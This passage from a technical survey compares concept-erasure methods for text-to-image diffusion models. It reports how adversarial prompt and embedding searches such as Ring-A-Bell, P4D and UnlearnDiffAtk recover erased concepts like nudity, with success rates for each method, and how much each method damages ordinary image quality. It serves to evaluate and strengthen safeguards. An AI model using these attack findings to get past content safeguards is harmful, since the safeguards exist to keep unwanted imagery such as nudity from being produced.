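| STEREO | Denoiser | Not counted | 40 minutes |
| RECE | Key and value matrices | 3 | 3 seconds |
| S-GRACE | Text encoder | 32 | 4 minutes |

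### Searching and erasing in turn

A narrow edit to a concept's name leaves other embeddings that still make the model draw the concept. Receler, AdvUnlearn, STEREO and S-GRACE all search for these embeddings, then train the model to stop responding to them. Han and colleagues' alternating search took the same two steps but kept the embeddings rather than the retrained model.

The search often takes the most time, accounting for 950 of AdvUnlearn's 1,170 minutes. Like UnlearnDiffAtk, it scores an input by the model's noise-prediction error, which must be averaged over many noise samples to be accurate. When Yin and colleagues used fewer samples on three partly erased models, the average score for how closely the resulting pictures matched the concept fell from 26.2 with 100 samples to 25.0 with 10 and 23.8 with one. If a method trains against poor embeddings, a better search can find more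 ways to recover the concept.

S-GRACE uses a single sample but adds a term that keeps the embedding $v$ close in meaning to the concept's name $c$, as judged by the original text encoder $f$:

$$\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,v)\big\|^2+\lambda\,\big[1-\cos\big(f(c),f(v)\big)\big].$$

With a moderate $\lambda$, UnlearnDiffAtk later recovered nudity for 12.68% of prompts, compared with 73.94% when $\lambda$ was zero. Making $\lambda$ five times larger raised the rate to 37.32%, perhaps because it kept the search too close to the name to find anything new.

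STEREO separates the two steps more sharply. Its first stage searches the embedding space for weaknesses, and its second erases the concept while protecting others (as described in *ActErase*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The search relies on textual inversion, which Pham and colleagues used in 2023 to recover concepts.

### Repeated edits by formula

RECE applies the same idea to UCE's formula. According to Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, it solves the least-squares problem repeatedly, taking an attacker's perspective. The earlier example with three-number text vectors shows why this could help. UCE's edit had left the matrix

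$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0.9 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which blocked the name $(1,0,0)$ but missed the phrase $(0,0,1)$. Before the edit, the name produced the output $(1,0)$. An attacker would look for an input $v$ that still produces it, and the shortest solution of $Wv=(1,0)$ is $v=(0,-\tfrac{1}{9},\tfrac{10}{9})$, which is mostly the missed phrase. If a second edit sends $v$ to zero, keeps the name at zero and preserves the harmless input $(0,1,0)$, the matrix becomes

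$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The phrase no longer produces the concept but still produces its harmless part, even though the editor didn't have the phrase in advance. The editor has to stop preserving the phrase's old output, because that conflicts with removing the concept.

The example also shows the likely drawback. No input can now produce any output in the concept's direction, so if the phrase named a related dog breed that needed some of that output, the model would draw that breed less well too.

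### Erasure inside the text encoder

S-GRACE and HiRM work on the encoder, which the older methods share and leave unchanged. In its erasing step, S-GRACE trains a new encoder $f_\theta$ to minimize

$$\big[1+\cos\big(f(c),f_\theta(v)\big)\big]+\alpha\big[1-\cos\big(f(v),f_\theta(v)\big)\big]+\beta\,\big\|f(a)-f_\theta(a)\big\|^2,$$

averaged over the embeddings $v$ and a set of harmless prompts $a$. The first term pushes the encoding of $v$ away from the concept, the second keeps it near its old encoding, and the third holds the harmless prompts in place. When Yin and colleagues removed the second term, UnlearnDiffAtk never succeeded, but the model could no longer make coherent pictures of anything.

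HiRM does without a search. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, train only the first of the encoder's blocks but define the goal at the last one. Earlier studies had traced visual attributes to the first block and found that the full meaning of a prompt forms only near the end. For a prompt that names the concept, one version, HiRM-R, pulls each token's final vector $h_i$ toward a random direction $\hat r_i$ of fixed length $s$:

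$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|h_i-s\,\hat r_i\big\|^2 .$$

The other version, HiRM-S, pulls the vectors toward a related but harmless meaning, such as "painting" for Van Gogh. Nudity has no obvious substitute, so Lee and colleagues take the encoding of a nudity-related prompt and subtract a concept vector made with Ring-A-Bell's method.

### Resisting a fixed prompt set

*M-ErasureBench* (December 2025) tested ESD, UCE and Receler on ten everyday categories, such as airplanes and cats. It used several kinds of input, including Ring-A-Bell prompts and embeddings learned on either the unerased model or the erased one. An object detector gave these rates of concept reproduction:

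| Input | Unerased | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 96.1% | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompts | 95.0% | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embeddings learned on the unerased model | – | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| The same, learned from slightly altered pictures | – | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Embeddings learned on the erased model | – | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |

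Ring-A-Bell's prompts raised the average rate on ESD and UCE but not on Receler. Receler's average stayed flat because the rate for automobiles rose from 50.67% to 78.89%, while the average for the other nine categories fell from 11.0% to 7.7%.

That resistance guarantees little against embeddings learned on the erased model itself. Embeddings learned on the unerased model reached 12.4% on Receler, while those learned on Receler reached 56.0%. Both tests used the same kind of reference pictures and the same technique, but only the second search could adapt to Receler.

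A fixed prompt set measures how often those particular prompts succeed, while a search looks for any input that succeeds. If 95 fixed prompts all fail, we can be fairly confident that fewer than about 3% of prompts made in the same way would work, but this estimate doesn't apply to prompts made in other ways. If the defense was trained against inputs much like those in the set, the test mostly confirms that the training worked.

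Yin and colleagues' results show the same contrast for text. They ran every test in the rows below themselves, with Ring-A-Bell as the search that doesn't use the erased model and P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk as new searches against it:

| Erased model and concept | Ordinary prompts | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receler, parachute | 2% | 2% | 32% | 36% |
| Receler, church | 0% | 0% | 6% | 6% |
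| Receler, Van Gogh | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RECE, parachute | 2% | 4% | 26% | 40% |
| RECE, church | 4% | 0% | 46% | 54% |
| STEREO, nudity | 3.5% | 7.8% | 29.6% | 31.0% |
| S-GRACE, nudity | 2.1% | 5.6% | 14.8% | 12.7% |
| S-GRACE, violence | 6.9% | 6.9% | 38.6% | 37.6% |

Some of the gap may come from the search testing many candidates for each prompt. This explanation applies less to the embeddings in *M-ErasureBench*, which had the same training budget whichever model they were learned on.

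Van Gogh's style on Receler is the only case in the table where the new searches also failed, though a stronger search might do better. For nudity, Kolton and colleagues' trained policy usually succeeded on AdvUnlearn, where UnlearnDiffAtk mostly failed. BEAP succeeded on Receler for nearly every nudity prompt.

Learned embeddings recovered nudity from AdvUnlearn at a rate of 57.75% and from S-GRACE at 59.86%, but from STEREO at only 5.63%. STEREO had been trained against embeddings of this kind, yet 31% of UnlearnDiffAtk's searches still succeeded against it. Training against one kind of search evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to another, even if the other is limited to ordinary text and so has fewer possible inputs.

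### Ring-A-Bell results for current methods

Ring-A-Bell remains the usual fixed test for new methods. The table gives its success rates for nudity from four papers, three of them from 2026. The rates from Lee and colleagues and from Sun and colleagues are for the 16-token prompts.

| Erased model | Lee and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
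| ESD | 79% | 70% | 60% | 26% |
| UCE | 6% | 33% | 73% | – |
| RECE | 1% | 13% | – | 13% |
| STEREO | – | – | 1% | 8% |
| AdvUnlearn | – | – | – | 17% |
| Receler | – | – | – | 1% |
| The paper's own method | 0% (HiRM-R) | 30% (NLCE) | 0% (ActErase) | 6% (S-GRACE) |

NLCE edits the key and value matrices, then uses attention to locate regions with leftover traces of the concept and clears those traces. ActErase replaces some of the denoiser's internal activations with ones recorded from a harmless prompt.

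The new methods do well, but the scores can't be used to rank methods across papers. UCE's score ranges from 6% to 73%, probably in part because Lee and colleagues erased nine nudity-related terms with every method, which would cover much more of the space around the name than a single term. The papers also count prompts differently. Sun and colleagues' percentages fit a total of 89 prompts rather than the original 95, so they probably left out those that failed on the unerased model. The two RECE figures may come from a single measurement, since both are 13.38% and Yin and colleagues took theirs from earlier work.

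Ring-A-Bell's prompts succeeded against HiRM-R 0% to 2.11% of the time, depending on their length, but UnlearnDiffAtk's searches succeeded 22.54% of the time. HiRM-S did about as well against Ring-A-Bell, at 0% to 1.05%, though this test is hardly independent because HiRM-S's training target contains a concept vector made using Ring-A-Bell's method.

A test named after an adaptive search may not be adaptive. Sun and colleagues report that UnlearnDiffAtk never succeeded on STEREO, while Yin and colleagues report a 31% success rate. Sun and colleagues' percentages for P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk fit totals of just over 100 prompts for every model. This suggests that they reused existing prompts instead of searching again. If so, these prompt sets were also fixed.

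### Moving an erased encoder to another model

An erased encoder allows an unusually direct test of what the encoder contributes, because it also fits other generators built around the same encoder. Yin and colleagues took the encoder from which S-GRACE had erased nudity and put it into Stable Diffusion v1.5 and two variants, DreamShaper and Protogen. The success rates are for UnlearnDiffAtk:

| Model | Original encoder | S-GRACE's encoder |
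|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 100% | 12.68% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 95.74% | 22.70% |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 43.97% |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 23.24% |

These denoisers are the unmodified originals and have lost nothing, so the reductions must come from the encoder. This is good evidence that the encoder is a shared route to the concept, and that blocking it in one place protects several models.

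The protection weakened when the encoder was paired with other denoisers, most of all with DreamShaper's. S-GRACE chose its training embeddings by how v1.4's denoiser responded to them, and another denoiser may respond to encodings that don't affect v1.4's. Yin and colleagues don't say whether they searched for new prompts on each combination or reused those from v1.4. If they reused prompts, a new search could raise the rates in the last column.

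Lee and colleagues also moved HiRM-R's encoder to Flux1.dev, a newer generator with a different architecture. Ring-A-Bell's prompts produced nudity 87% to 88% of the time on the unerased Flux and 38% to 44% of the time with HiRM-R's encoder. Flux also uses a second text encoder, T5, which HiRM doesn't modify, so T5 may account for some of the remaining successes.

Combining this encoder with an erased denoiser worked better than either alone. Of the 16-token prompts, 41.05% got past ESD on Flux, 37.89% got past HiRM-R, and 12.63% got past the combination. If the two edits had blocked prompts independently, about 16% would have got past both. They therefore seem to block largely different prompts, as expected if the encoder and the denoiser are separate routes. Lee and colleagues report no adaptive search on Flux.

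### Probing and checking the image

Probes that work on the image have produced mixed results against these defenses. Lee and colleagues repeated two tests designed by Lu and colleagues. In one, the unerased model ran the first five denoising steps, and HiRM-S then completed the erased concept 9.4% of the time, compared with 36.5% for RECE. In the other, which used extra noise, the rates were 7.0% and 13.0%.

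HiRM-S never changed the denoiser, so these low scores can't mean that it removed the concept there. Both tests still use prompts containing the concept's name, which the new encoder maps to something else. Testing the denoiser requires avoiding the encoder, as TINA does with its empty prompt.

*M-ErasureBench* includes such a probe, also based on inversion. When the inversion ran on the erased model, the concept returned in 92.9% of images from ESD, 94.9% from UCE and 94.4% from Receler. These high rates are weak evidence that the erased models retain the concept, because inverted noise can encode the picture itself, as TINA's success on a random network showed.

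The results from noise found on the unerased model are more informative. With this noise, the concept returned in 95.2% of images from UCE, 79.0% from Receler and 57.3% from ESD. UCE changes only how the denoiser uses text, so a model erased with UCE should behave almost like the unerased model when the prompt is empty.

Concept Corrector tries to catch the concept whichever route it takes. Meng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Corrector*, leave the weights alone and check the emerging image at two points during generation. The noisy image $x_t$ is hard to interpret, so they use the predicted noise $\hat\epsilon$ to estimate the finished one:

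$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

If a detector finds the concept in $\hat x_0$, cross-attention in the remaining steps takes its keys and values from a replacement concept. After the first check, the replacement covers only the region that attention links to the unwanted concept. After the second, the replacement covers the whole image, because features that appear late, such as a painter's style, can be spread across the image.

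This approach doesn't require the prompt to name the concept, so it should help against recovery prompts made of unrelated words. Meng and colleagues report that it reduced most of the six concepts they tested to within 5%. Their recovery prompts came from Ring-A-Bell, which doesn't take the detector into account. A harder test would search for prompts whose images the detector misses. As with SLD, anyone who has the weights can also switch the check off.

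IRECE, the defense in *M-ErasureBench*, also acts on the image during generation. At one step, it uses attention maps to find the region linked to the concept and replaces that region with fresh noise. Against noise inverted on the erased model, it cut the rate from 94.4% to 42.2% on Receler and from 94.9% to 54.4% on UCE.

### The cost to other images

Most papers measure damage with ordinary captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its caption, and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far a set of images departs from a reference set, so a lower FID is better. After nudity erasure, Yin and colleagues give these scores:

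| Model | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Unerased | 31.34 | 14.05 |
| Receler | 31.02 | 14.10 |
| RECE | 30.95 | 14.45 |
| STEREO | 30.23 | 15.70 |
| S-GRACE | 29.44 | 15.01 |
| AdvUnlearn | 29.30 | 15.04 |

The two encoder methods lost the most agreement with the caption. S-GRACE scored 31.22 after erasing Van Gogh's style, so this loss isn't inevitable. Nudity may overlap more with ordinary pictures of people than Van Gogh's style does.

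The damage to the model also depends on how widely a method erases. In this table, RECE lowered the CLIP score by about 1%. When Lee and colleagues used it to erase all nine nudity-related terms, it blocked nearly every Ring-A-Bell prompt but lowered the score by 12%. Sun and colleagues also measured more damage from STEREO, with an FID of 25.96 compared with 17.00 for the unerased model.

Shi and colleagues tested directly for damage to closely related concepts, which everyday captions can miss. After RECE erased ten dog breeds, a classifier recognized the right breed in only 19.5% of pictures of other breeds. When RECE erased one celebrity and the prompt asked for two, the other person came out correctly in 20% to 47% of pictures, depending on who had been erased. The matrix example predicts this kind of loss, although UCE's single edit did even worse on the dogs, at 10.2%.

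In tests by Lu and colleagues, HiRM-S drew 81.1% of unrelated concepts correctly, compared with 71.7% for RECE and about half for STEREO. Erasing several concepts was harder. When Lee and colleagues merged separate HiRM edits for six painting styles, accuracy on other styles fell to 65.56%. NLCE, which explicitly protects related concepts, kept 91.9% accuracy on other dogs after erasing ten breeds, but drew the erased breeds 26.8% of the time, compared with 2.0% for RECE.
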